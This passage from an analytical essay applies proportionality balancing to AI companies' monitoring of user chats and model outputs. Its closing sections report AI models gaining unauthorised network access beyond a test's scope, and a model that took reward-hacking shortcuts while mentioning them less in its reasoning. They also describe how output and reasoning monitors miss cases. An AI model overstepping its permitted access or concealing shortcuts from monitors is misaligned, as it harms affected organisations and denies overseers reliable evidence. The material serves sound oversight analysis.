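| Plausible | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Barely tenable | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

With these weights, no interference can fail the test. The top of the fraction is at most 4 (4 × 1 × 1), and the bottom is at least 4 (4 × 4 × 1/4), so the result never exceeds 1. The company could read every laboratory's chats in full and keep them for ever, and the worst result would be a stalemate. Alexy's nine-grade scale doesn't help if the reviewer uses it throughout, with reliability going down to 1/256. The top is then at most 256 (256 × 1 × 1) and the bottom at least 256 (256 × 256 × 1/256), so the result still can't exceed 1.

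This result has some merit. A 1% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which is a large harm compared with embarrassing some biologists. Evidence about events that have never happened is nearly always weak, and a company that waits for better evidence may not get it until an attack happens.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2006) accepted part of this argument. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia searched for hidden terrorists by collecting data from universities, residence registers and a central register of foreigners on men born between 1960 and 1983. They were looking for Muslim students and former students from certain countries. Gorzoni reports in *Structuring balancing within rational standards* that the police received data on about 5.2 million people. Ruling on a Moroccan student's complaint,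 the court held that the required probability of harm may fall as the threatened harm grows and as the interference becomes lighter. It also held that the constitution did not require the police to wait until an attack was imminent, because by then a search would usually come too late.

But the court required a sufficient probability of harm even when exceptionally weighty interests were at stake, and for a search like this one, that probability had to be based on specific facts. A general threat of terrorism was not enough, so the student won by six votes to two.

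Gorzoni reads this decision as support for the weight formula, since the judges considered the severity of the interference, the importance of security and the strength of the evidence. But the formula matches the decision only under some abstract weights. If the interference and the aim are both graded serious and the evidence barely tenable, equal abstract weights give a result of 4, and the search fails, as it did in court. If the aim's abstract weight is 4 and the right's is 1, the result is 1, and the police may go ahead. The court's minimum would have stopped them in both cases.

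Justice Haas, who dissented, thought the interference was minor, partly because people were effectively anonymous until the police had narrowed the list to fewer than a hundred. If the interference is graded as minor, the formula allows the search on the weakest evidence, even when the abstract weights are equal. Her disagreement with the majority was therefore largely about how intrusive the search was, which no formula can determine.

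Catastrophic stakes dominate the formula, which is a defect for two reasons. The first is that reliability cannot fall below 1/4. If the chance of preventing an attack were one in a million, someone reasoning about expected deaths would divide the benefit by a million, but the formula never divides it by more than four. So even a reviewer who cares only about saving lives should reject the manager's untested belief without some reason to think the reading has a real chance of working.

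The second is that the company has counted the size of the catastrophe in the abstract weight, W_j, when it belongs in I_j. Abstract weight is supposed to be independent of the facts of the case, and the number of people an epidemic might kill is one of those facts. Since I_j already includes it, the company is counting it twice. The company could reply that life simply matters more than privacy, which is a respectable view, but then the same 4 would apply to any measure that might save one life, and the company could justify reading almost anything. The result also depends on leaving privacy's abstract weight at 1. If it is 2, reading extracts on the weakest evidence gives a stalemate, and if it is 4, the measure fails again.

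A company that uses the formula should therefore keep to the standards of proof from stage two, such as test results for a moderate interference, however terrible the harm. This fits the epistemic law better than the formula does, because under that law the required certainty depends on the seriousness of the interference, with no exception for important aims. The drawback is that the standards will sometimes rule out a measure that would have prevented a disaster.

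While its evidence is weak, the company could still use software that blocks risky answers to the laboratories and keeps no records. The Federal Constitutional Court set a comparable condition in a 2023 ruling on software that analyses police data. It allowed legislators to drop the requirement of an identifiable danger only if they restrict the data and the methods so tightly that the interference becomes substantially less severe. Staff could start reading extracts once the company has tested whether readers can recognise a disguised request, and each reading should depend on what somebody wrote. A flag based mainly on the customer being a virology laboratory is too similar to the German police profile.

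### Weighing only the added benefit

So far the example has compared reading extracts with doing nothing. A stricter method is to compare it with the next-best alternative and weigh only the extra benefit against the extra intrusion.

The clearest model is the Supreme Court of Israel's *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel*, a 2004 case about the route of the separation fence in the West Bank. One stretch took in a hill that the military commander wanted to control, and it would have cut more than 13,000 farmers off from land and trees they depended on for their livelihood. A group of former senior officers proposed a route that did much less damage. The judges accepted the commander's opinion that this alternative was less secure, so his route passed the necessity stage. It failed at the balancing stage because the court found the difference in security "minute" compared with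 the difference in harm to the farmers. The court annulled the orders for that stretch.

The judgment distinguishes this "relative" test from the more common "absolute" one, which compares a measure's whole benefit with its whole harm. Under the absolute test, the commander could have counted all the security that a fence provides, even though the farmers' route would have provided most of it too. The German court's wording in the cannabis case also suggests a relative test, since the court weighs the restriction against the "increased protection" that a measure achieves.

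Suppose the company's blocking software already stops most of the attempts that readers would find, and nearly all the intrusion comes from the readers. Dropping the readers then causes a moderate loss (2) instead of a serious one. With equal abstract weights, the result rises from 0.5 to 1 if the evidence is reliable, and from 1 to 2 if it is plausible. With the aim's abstract weight at 4, the result for the weakest evidence rises from 0.5 to 1, or to 2 if the added benefit is only light, so the high stakes no longer guarantee that the measure survives.

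The relative test suits a company better because it follows from what Alexy means by importance. If the company dropped a measure, people's loss would depend on what the company did instead.

The judgement can still be hard. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, describes a later Israeli case about a general ban on the entry of spouses from the Occupied Territories. Five of the eleven judges thought the security the ban added over the earlier practice of examining each person individually was out of proportion to the added harm to human dignity. Five others thought it was proportionate, and the last judge rejected the ban at the necessity stage. A small extra benefit also does not always have a low grade. At stage three, reading chats in full found one more dangerous chat than reading extracts did, and that matters a great deal if the chat came from someone who would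 otherwise have got working instructions for a weapon.

The relative test can also give the wrong answer when safeguards overlap. Suppose blocking software, human readers and identity checks would each stop the same nine attackers out of ten. Dropping any one would barely reduce protection, so a reviewer who examines them separately could reject all three and leave the laboratories with no protection. The company should compare combinations of safeguards. It can start with the full set, remove the most intrusive one, estimate how much protection is lost, and repeat the estimate for the remaining safeguards before removing another.

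## Whether the weighing is indeterminate

At stage four, a reviewer grades an intrusion and a benefit and decides which counts for more. Many legal scholars think this decision is indeterminate, meaning that the method doesn't determine an answer, so the reviewer has to choose by personal preference. If they are right, a company could follow all four stages faithfully and still approve whatever it liked. The critics have four complaints, and a reply that answers one may not answer the others.

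### No rational standard

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that balancing has no rational standards, so judges weigh rights either arbitrarily or out of unexamined habit. The constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink held a similar view and therefore wanted courts to concentrate on suitability and necessity, then check only that everyone keeps a minimum of freedom.

Habermas's claim covers easy cases as well as hard ones. As Borowski points out in *On Apples and Oranges. Comment on Niels Petersen*, it implies that balancing never leads to a rational result, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Reading every user's conversations to prevent one stolen password a year is such a counterexample, since anyone could explain why it is a mistake. Alexy holds that argument can establish a single outcome in some cases, and that the method is worth having if there are enough of them.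 He has never held that balancing gives one right answer every time, though critics often attribute that view to him.

Alexy's point that people can defend grades with ordinary argument also holds in less obvious cases. Suppose one reviewer grades reading extracts from a laboratory's chats as a light intrusion because the account name is hidden. Another points out that only three laboratories in the world work on that strain of bacteria, so anyone in the field could guess the customer. The first reviewer must then either raise the grade or show that the extracts don't mention the strain, and neither reviewer has needed a theory of privacy to make their arguments.

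In harder cases people will still disagree after hearing the arguments, as they did over the magazine that called an officer a "born Murderer". Borowski replies that lawyers face the same uncertainty whenever they interpret a statute, and that critics demand a certainty from balancing that no other part of law provides. This defence works well for courts but less well for companies, because a court has earlier rulings to follow and often a higher court to correct it. A safety team that grades the same practice as moderate in March and light in June may have neither. The team can create something like precedent by keeping its past grades and the reasons for them, and by requiring any reviewer who departs from them to explain why.

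Schlink's alternative also has a drawback. Without the last stage, the password measure would pass unless it took away the minimum of privacy that everyone must keep. Deciding where that minimum lies would take much the same judgement about privacy and safety, made once and in advance.

### Values with no common measure

In a 1988 case about interstate commerce, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared balancing to deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Many critics think privacy and security are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure both. If so, saying that a gain in security "outweighs" a loss of privacy has no clear meaning.

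The legal philosophers Grégoire Webber and Francisco Urbina have developed the objection at length. Urbina poses a dilemma for defenders of proportionality. If balancing means choosing whatever protects the most value overall, it needs a common measure that does not exist. If it means open-ended moral reasoning, it needs no such measure but gives judges no legal guidance.

Critics often cite the American scholar Alexander Aleinikoff in support, but Borowski shows that they misread him. Aleinikoff thought that people who call balancing impossible overstate their case, since a shopper can weigh apples and oranges on the same scale or compare their prices. He thought the difficulty was finding a scale for constitutional interests that does not come from the judges' personal preferences.

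Alexy proposes the constitution as the common standard for weighing. Judges can ask how important privacy and security each are under the constitution, which both sides accept, without working out how much of one equals how much of the other. A company has no constitution, and its nearest substitutes are the laws that bind it and the promises it has made to users. If it has told customers that staff will open conversations only to prevent serious harm, two reviewers can at least ask which reading of that promise is more faithful. Such a promise is a weaker standard than a constitution because the company wrote it and can rewrite it. Even judges applying the same constitution may disagree about how important privacy and security are under it.

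The Brazilian constitutional scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva replies more directly that people can often compare things they cannot measure in the same units, because they compare a particular loss with a particular gain rather than privacy in general with security in general. For example, it would plainly be wrong to read a million diaries to prevent one sprained ankle, even though the two harms share no unit. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that incommensurable values can never be ranked. It helps less when the loss and the gain are both large.

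The philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity is useful for those cases. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The choice left over from stage three may be an example. Reading 108 conversations in full finds 8 dangerous chats, while reading extracts finds 7. Suppose a reviewer cannot rank these options. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it better. Shortening storage for full reading from 30 days to 29 is an improvement, but it would be strange if that settled the question, so the options are probably on a par.

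Further weighing will not help a reviewer choose between options that are on a par. As with ties in Alexy's formula, the choice should depend on the burden of justification, so the company should use the milder option.

Incommensurability also causes some difficulty at the necessity stage, which critics of balancing usually treat as less problematic. Suppose one version of a measure shows reviewers the user's name but deletes the chat after a day, and another hides the name but keeps the chat for a month. Someone comparing the two can't determine which is less intrusive by counting, because exposure to a reader and exposure over time are different kinds of harm. The comparison is easy only when one version is at least as mild as the other in every respect.

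### Arbitrary numbers

Niels Petersen, a German constitutional lawyer, accepts that people can rank intrusions but objects to Alexy's arithmetic. The grades light, moderate and serious form an ordinal scale, which shows their order but not the distances between them. People can agree that a serious intrusion is worse than a moderate one without agreeing that it is twice as bad. Alexy nevertheless assigns the grades the values 1, 2 and 4, then multiplies and divides. Petersen points out that Alexy could equally have chosen 1, 10 and 15.

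The choice can determine the outcome of a case. Suppose a company replaces every display name in its group chats with a random number to stop users impersonating each other. This seriously interferes with the freedom to choose a display name, which has a low abstract weight. Preventing impersonation is moderately important in this case and has a moderate abstract weight, and the evidence on both sides is reliable. Alexy's formula divides the intrusion side by the aim side, and the right prevails if the result is above 1.

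| Values for light, moderate, serious | Intrusion × its abstract weight | Importance of aim × its abstract weight | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1.25 | The right wins |
| 1, 10, 15 | 15 × 1 = 15 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0.15 | The measure wins |

The three scales rank the grades in the same order, and the judgements about names and impersonation have not changed. Alexy doubles the values because severe interference is especially hard to justify. That reason supports a larger gap between moderate and serious than between light and moderate, but it does not explain why the top value should be 4 rather than 5.

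Comparisons of a single factor never flip in this way. If the abstract weights and the evidence are equal on both sides, they cancel, leaving the grade of the intrusion divided by the grade of the aim. For a serious intrusion and a moderate aim, that ratio is above 1 on any scale that puts the grades in the right order, whether it comes out as 4/2, 5/2 or 15/10. The answer can flip only when each side is ahead on a different factor, because the reviewer then has to know how much of one lead makes up for the other.

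With two factors and three grades for each, there are 9 ways to grade the right and 9 ways to grade the aim, which makes 81 combinations. If both factors use the same scale and the evidence is equally good on both sides, the outcome depends on the numbers assigned to the grades in only 4 of these combinations. In all 4, one side has a serious and a light grade and the other has two moderate ones, as in the example above. In the other 77, every scale that puts the grades in the correct order gives the same outcome.

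Uncertain evidence makes the problem much bigger. With three grades of reliability on each side, the outcome depends on the numbers in 222 of 729 combinations, or about 30%. The share among real disputes may well be higher, because one-sided cases are less likely to reach a reviewer.

The choice of scale changes the result for the biology laboratories from the previous section. Reading extracts was a moderate intrusion, the aim was serious and the evidence was plausible, which gave a result of exactly 1. If the reliability values stay the same but the grades become 1, 2 and 5, the result is 0.8 (2 / (5 × 1/2)) and the company may read the extracts. If the grades are 1, 10 and 15, the result is about 1.33 (10 / (15 × 1/2)) and the company may not. If the evidence is reliable, reading extracts passes on every scale, because the only remaining difference is that the aim is serious and the intrusion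 is moderate.

Borowski replies to Petersen that the numbers only illustrate a conclusion that lawyers reach by argument, and that a ranking is enough to decide a case because nobody needs to know by how much the winning side wins. Borowski also argues that a three-step scale is almost as easy to justify as a plain ranking and permits the formula's multiplication and division. The first reply is sound when one side's grades are at least as high as the other's throughout. The second does not answer Petersen, because all three scales in the table have three steps and still give three different outcomes.

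Reviewers can therefore keep the grades and drop the multiplication. They should first check whether one side is at least as high as the other on every factor. If it is, that settles the question, whatever numbers the grades are given. If each side is higher on some factor, they should state the trade-off in words and defend it, because a score such as 0.8 would make the judgement look more exact than it is. They might write, for example, "we accept a moderate intrusion on weak evidence because the harm would be serious".

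### Hidden moral argument

The Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis thinks that proportionality lets judges weigh interests that should not count against a right at all, however strongly people hold them. He objects to a 1994 case in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a Tyrolean court had not violated free expression by ordering the seizure of a satirical film that insulted Christian beliefs. The European Court reached this conclusion partly because the authorities were protecting religious people's feelings. Tsakyrakis adds that the language of weights lets judges present a moral choice as a neutral measurement.

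Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, answers that a neutral version of the test would be seriously flawed, but that nothing in the test requires neutrality. When the European Court of Human Rights considered Britain's ban on homosexuals in the armed forces, it did not count disapproval of homosexuality as a reason for the ban. Möller holds that courts should exclude such reasons at the legitimate-aim stage, and that this takes a moral argument. A court that lets a bad reason through has misapplied the test, so its mistake does not show that the test itself is flawed.

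Möller also distinguishes two things that lawyers call balancing. In interest balancing, a judge measures each side and compares the totals. In what he calls balancing as reasoning, a judge considers every relevant reason and argues for a conclusion, which may not depend on totals. For example, almost everyone would call it disproportionate for a state to kill one randomly chosen person to give organs to five others, even though five lives seem to outweigh one. They would object because nobody may demand that sacrifice from a person for others' benefit.

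A company faces milder versions of this question. Suppose a virologist who has done nothing wrong triggers the weapons classifier every week, and each time an employee reads her messages and pauses her access. The intrusions on her may be small compared with the protection millions of people get. A reviewer should still ask whether the company may demand this much from one customer, and adding up everyone's interests will not answer that.

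Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, defenders of Alexy, reply to Tsakyrakis that the formal structure and moral argument depend on each other. Alexy separates internal justification, which concerns whether a conclusion follows from the grades, from external justification, which concerns whether the grades are right. Moral argument is part of external justification, so on this view a judge who assigns the grade "serious" must also give reasons for it.

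These replies rebut the charge of neutrality, but they lead to the other half of Urbina's dilemma. The more the last stage becomes general moral reasoning, the less the procedure guides the decision. The best available answer is that the procedure divides one large moral question into smaller ones: how bad the intrusion is, how bad the loss would be without the measure, and how good the evidence is. Critics can then identify the step they disagree with, which makes a decision easier to challenge, though perhaps no easier to predict.

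Tsakyrakis's complaint gives a company good reason to list at stage one the interests that never count in favour of monitoring. Dislike of what users lawfully write is an obvious candidate, since staff who read chats will come across political opinions and sexual fantasies that offend them. Another is those staff members' curiosity. Without such a list, the company could count these interests at stage four by giving them a respectable name such as "community trust".

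### How judges use the last stage

If balancing were as free as its critics fear, constitutional courts would be striking down laws because the judges valued something more than parliament did. Petersen went through the official reports of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to see whether this happens. He picked out every judgment in which the court struck down a statute at the last stage of the test, and found that more than 85% relied on one or more of four narrower arguments:

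- Shifting the cost. The state of Hesse made publishers give free copies of every publication to certain libraries. The court accepted the aim but held that the state had to compensate a publisher of expensive art catalogues with small print runs.
- Inconsistency. A statute required publication when someone was declared legally incapable because of alcoholism or wasteful spending, supposedly to protect the people who did business with them. These were only about 10% of all such declarations, and the same concern applied to the rest. The court inferred that the rule served mainly to stigmatise.
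- Poor fit. Hoof-care specialists had to obtain the full qualifications of a farrier, including for techniques they would never use. In 2007 the court held that theoretical knowledge of those techniques was enough, since they could refer a horse to a farrier.
- Individual hardship. The court accepts a law in general but makes an exception for a group that it burdens unusually heavily. The art publisher is an example of this too, because publishers of cheap books got no compensation.

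Most of the remaining cases concerned criminal law or procedure. In those cases the court did weigh the aim against the right, but it made only marginal corrections, such as shortening the list of crimes for which the police could use a method. Alexy's examples look different partly because of how he chose them. The court upheld the law in both the tobacco and cannabis cases, and the *Titanic* case was a dispute between a magazine and an individual.

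The four arguments are useful to a company because they require less weighing than an overall verdict. Before comparing privacy with safety in general, a reviewer can ask whether the company could bear a burden it now places on users, for example by paying a laboratory for days lost to a mistaken pause. She can also ask why the company scans its chat app but not an equally risky developer interface, whether a slightly less effective version would avoid most of the intrusion, and whether one group, such as virologists, needs a quick way to clear repeated false flags.

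Petersen's results are limited because he assigned the judgments to categories himself, and because the reasons that judges publish may not be the ones that persuaded them. The arguments also contain some weighing. In the hoof-care case, the court could not rule out that the wider qualification had a small benefit, and it still had to decide that the burden was greater.

The German argument from poor fit resembles the looser Canadian reading of necessity. In a later book comparing Germany, Canada and South Africa, Petersen concluded that the test gives judges considerable discretion, but that none of the three constitutional courts had used it to take over political decisions. He attributed this restraint largely to institutional constraints on judges, who work alongside a parliament and government with powers of their own. A company that reviews its own monitoring has no such constraint,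 so it cannot assume its reviewers will be equally restrained.

### How facts and politics affect experts

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) reports an experiment on what influences individual lawyers, which may differ from what courts are willing to write in their judgments. The experiment was run in the summer of 2013 with 331 Israeli legal experts. Half were master's students in law at five universities, and the other half worked in the public or private sector.

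Each expert read one of 16 versions of a plan for the army to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions combined four goals with four versions of the harm. The goals ranged from punishment to preventing an attack to preventing a severe attack by killing senior operatives. The harm varied by whether an arrest was feasible, whether the targets' car was in a city, and whether they rode a motorcycle, which is less likely to carry an uninvolved passenger. The experts answered a yes-or-no question for each of the four stages and rated the plan's overall proportionality from 1 to 6. They also placed themselves on a five-point political scale.

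The facts made a clear difference. Experts were 20 percentage points more likely to find a plan proportionate if it aimed to prevent an attack instead of punishing one, and about 24 points more likely if the car was outside a city. But they did not respond measurably to the severity of the expected attack, which should be central to how important the aim is. The wording used to vary severity may have been too weak for them to notice.

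Politics made a larger difference. The probability of finding a plan proportionate was 90.9% for hawks, 78.1% for people in the centre and 52.1% for doves. Hawks and doves seem to have started with different views but adjusted them by similar amounts in response to the facts. There was no sign that hawks ignored the risk to bystanders or that doves ignored the benefit of prevention.

The experts largely agreed on what makes one plan better than another, which would be surprising if nobody could compare the values. But they disagreed about how good a plan has to be before it is acceptable. This pattern supports a position between fully defending balancing and fully rejecting it. A company should therefore trust stage four more for comparing versions of a measure than for judging whether a single version is acceptable.

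Roughly half of the plans passed the full four-stage test, compared with about three-quarters on the balancing question alone, so the earlier stages rejected plans that balancing would have allowed. But the full test did not reduce the influence of politics. If anything, the gap between hawks and doves was slightly wider than on the balancing question alone.

This result gives some reason to doubt that more steps will make reviewers more impartial, though the experiment did not test this directly. Every expert answered the questions for all the stages before giving an overall rating, so no group judged the plans without any structure. The link with politics is also a correlation. Few subjects in Israel are as politically charged as targeted killing, so lawyers might divide less sharply over how long to keep a chat log.

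A company can measure its own version of the gap with little effort. It could give the same description of a measure to several people from the safety team and several who work on privacy, and have them grade it separately before they talk. If the two groups rank the alternatives in the same order but disagree about which are acceptable, the company knows the disagreement is about where to set the threshold.

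### Language models as reviewers

A company with many measures to review may want a language model to write the first draft of each review. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, warn that a human judge can check only so much of an AI assistant's work, which leaves room for hidden ideological bias and for manipulation by the parties. A busy safety reviewer can also check only so much of a model's draft, so the same risks apply.

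Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason to a decision. In one setting, the model got no instructions about the legal test. In another, it got steps written by a legal expert: interference, lawfulness, legitimate aim, and necessity in a democratic society, which includes proportionality. In a third, it worked out the steps from the court's own guide. Three senior law students compared its reasoning on 22 cases with the court's.

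The model followed the structure even without instructions, performing 96% of the steps, and with the expert's instructions it performed practically all of them. The students rated its reasoning as fairly thorough, at 3.95 out of 5 without instructions and 4.45 with the expert's. But the model correctly predicted the court's decision in only 77% to 82% of cases, and a program that always answered "violation" would have been right in 77%. Its predictions were no more likely to be correct when its reasoning was more thorough.

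The students found the most serious shortcomings in the last step. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, prison authorities withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court found this proportionate because outsiders could hide messages in large bundles of paper, and it would be unreasonable to make guards check every page. The model's analysis missed this practical point and scored 2 out of 5 for proportionality. A safety reviewer needs practical knowledge of this kind, such as how many flags a team can read in a day.

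A second model is a poor check on the first. Raina and colleagues had three other leading models grade the same answers. The models agreed with one another more than the students agreed among themselves, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). If three models approved an assessment, a company might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when it mostly reflects tendencies the models share.

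Two other tests suggest that wording can change a model's answer. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) reports that 19 models labelled fewer than 70% of constitutional reasoning tasks correctly over 196,000 evaluations, and that logically irrelevant features of the reasoning heavily influenced them. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), researchers asked models to judge invented actions that restricted rights for goals such as public safety. The models were more willing to accept restrictions during a natural disaster than during civil unrest or in ordinary times, which might be reasonable, since a disaster can change what is necessary. But their answers also shifted substantially when the researchers told them to act as a champion of individual rights or of government authority, although this changed nothing about the case.

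The evidence is thin for current purposes. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, the students scored only 22 of the 30 cases, and about half of all 30 could have appeared in GPT-5.4's training data. None of these studies covered a company's monitoring decisions. Newer models may well be better at the practical side of proportionality, and a company can check this by testing them on its own past decisions.

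Until it has done so, a model is better suited to checking that an assessment is complete than to making the final judgement. A reviewer could even make use of the sensitivity to roles by having a model draft the assessment twice, once as an advocate for users and once as an advocate for the safety team, and then comparing the grades. A person has to decide where the drafts differ.

### Which parts of the procedure survive

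The objections do different amounts of damage, and none of them justifies abandoning all four stages.

| Objection | What a reviewer should give up | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| No rational standard | The expectation of one right answer in every case | Clear cases, and grades backed by reasons |
| No common measure | Totals that add privacy and safety together | Comparisons of particular losses and gains, with the burden of justification where options are on a par |
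| Arbitrary numbers | Any outcome that depends on the choice of scale | Outcomes that hold on every scale, and the formula as a list of things to grade |
| Hidden moral argument | Any claim that the weighing is neutral | The exclusion of improper interests at stage one, and moral reasons written beside each grade |

A reviewer who accepts all of this can still reject two of the five ways of looking for biological weapons work among 10 million chats. At stage three she can rule out reading chats at random and reading every flagged conversation, and neither decision requires her to compare privacy with safety.

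The option of doing nothing new still has to be weighed against the others, but the comparison is easy if the evidence is good. Doing nothing new would miss 7 people seeking help with a weapon to spare about 108 users from having a stranger read an extract without their name. The critics have a point about the remaining choice, between full reading and extracts, because careful reviewers could disagree and no formula would show which of them was wrong. The company would have to explain why finding one more dangerous chat justifies full reading, and use extracts if it could not.

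## Applying the test to monitoring of model outputs

Every interference weighed so far affected a person, such as a virologist whose chats an employee opened. Monitoring a model's outputs often interferes with nobody. Suppose a company has an AI agent repair its billing software using invented customer records, while a second program checks each command the agent issues and the reasoning it writes beforehand. The test starts only once somebody has shown an interference, and no user or employee can show one here. Unless the agent itself has interests that count, which people dispute, the monitoring's only drawbacks are the expense, the delay and any good work it stops by mistake.

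### When nobody's rights are at stake

A company in this position owes nobody a justification, so if two monitors look equally worthwhile, it may as well choose the stricter one. The main drawback becomes the company's own expenses, which count for little when weighed against users' privacy. The review becomes close to a cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares how much each measure achieves for its price. The graph that Mougan and colleagues propose for evaluations required by regulators would work here almost unchanged.

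The early stages of the test are still worth applying because they catch waste. A monitor with a vague aim will always seem useful, and one that never finds anything wastes money even if it intrudes on nobody.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how this works. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what models wrote and did, including in tests and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%),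 which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

If each review by Claude cost one cent (an invented price), the first scan would have cut the bill from $4.8 million to $92,000. A company can decide how widely to search its own test records largely on cost. But to search 481 million customer chats, it would have to justify the scanning to people nobody suspected of anything.

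Monitoring a model's outputs affects users' privacy whenever those outputs repeat what users wrote. A model that summarises a patient's letter produces a text about the patient, and an agent that tidies an inbox leaves logs containing other people's emails. The model's written reasoning can reveal even more than the chat. A woman might ask for help with a message to her manager about taking some mornings off, and the model might write in its reasoning that she is probably having fertility treatment. She never said so, and she may not know that the text exists. A company should grade the intrusion of reading this reasoning at least as severely as reading her chat, even if it describes the practice as monitoring the model.

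Wrongly blocking an answer also affects the user, though it reveals nothing about her. Nobody has a general right to use a private company's AI model, but a researcher's interest in finishing her work deserves some protection. The block is therefore an interference, though usually a light one.

| What the company monitors | Who bears the burden | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that use invented data | The company, in money and staff time | Cost-effectiveness |
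| Answers that contain nothing private but that software may block | Users, in delay and lost work | The four stages, usually for a light interference |
| Answers, actions or reasoning that repeat private text | Users and the people they mention | The four stages, as for reading the chat itself |

Real logs mix personal and non-personal data, so the company needs default rules. It could treat all customer traffic as personal unless it has tested software that removes private details. It could treat internal transcripts as free of personal data only if the engineers who built the task confirm that they invented the records.

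### What the monitoring is for

Monitoring can aim to stop actions outside an agent's assigned task before they affect anyone else. This aim is more testable than "checking that the model is aligned", which is as vague as "safety".

There is good reason to monitor model outputs, because the kind of harm that monitoring is meant to prevent has already occurred. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its public models were off, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary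 use.

The aims that monitoring can serve depend partly on when it happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates asynchronous monitoring, which examines records afterwards, from blocking interventions, such as classifiers that can stop an action. A company that reads its agents' logs the morning after one of them deletes a database can learn from the deletion, but it has not prevented it. Learning from faults is also a legitimate aim, but the company can't claim at stage four that reading old logs prevents those faults.

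### Whether the monitoring works

A monitor does not help while it is switched off or covers the wrong records. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The company discovered the gap only while assembling transcripts for outside evaluators. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. At stage two, a reviewer should ask for regular proof that the monitor is running and covers what the company thinks it covers.

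Written reasoning is an attractive thing to monitor because a model may state in plain words what it is about to do. It is also easy to spoil. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, compares the start of the run with the end:

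- Wording about hacking became 61% less frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
- Features of the finished work that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common.

After this training, the reasoning was a worse source of evidence, although anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought it a great success. Software that reads only the reasoning can catch at most the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions, so the largest share it could catch fell from 88.8% to 63.6%.

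The 61% figure probably reflects how often certain words appeared. It does not measure the fall in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to, which would have been only about 28% (from 88.8 to 63.6 in every 100) if the model had taken the same number of shortcuts throughout.

In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the thoughts, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty led to more shortcuts, because the comparison concerns only the wording. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

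Reading the reasoning and penalising it are separate measures. Reading can pass stage two, since the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run. A penalty meant to reduce shortcuts would fail on this evidence, and it would also make reading the reasoning less useful. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The problem is not confined to Google, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure among the matters in Anthropic's August report.

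Reasoning may become less informative even without a penalty. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So a company should repeat stage two for every new model.

One response is to inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, and translate them into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. For now, these tools can supplement the reading of outputs, but a company could not cite them at stage three as an equally effective replacement.

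### What an outside review found

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

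At stage four, it matters why the risk is low, because a company can credit monitoring only with the safety it adds. If the risk is low mostly because the models' abilities are limited, switching the monitoring off today might cause a smaller loss than the word "catastrophic" implies. The company would then have a weak case for reading more of its users' text to watch the model. The case for monitoring its internal agents is stronger, because this need not intrude on anyone's privacy and the next model may be capable of much more.

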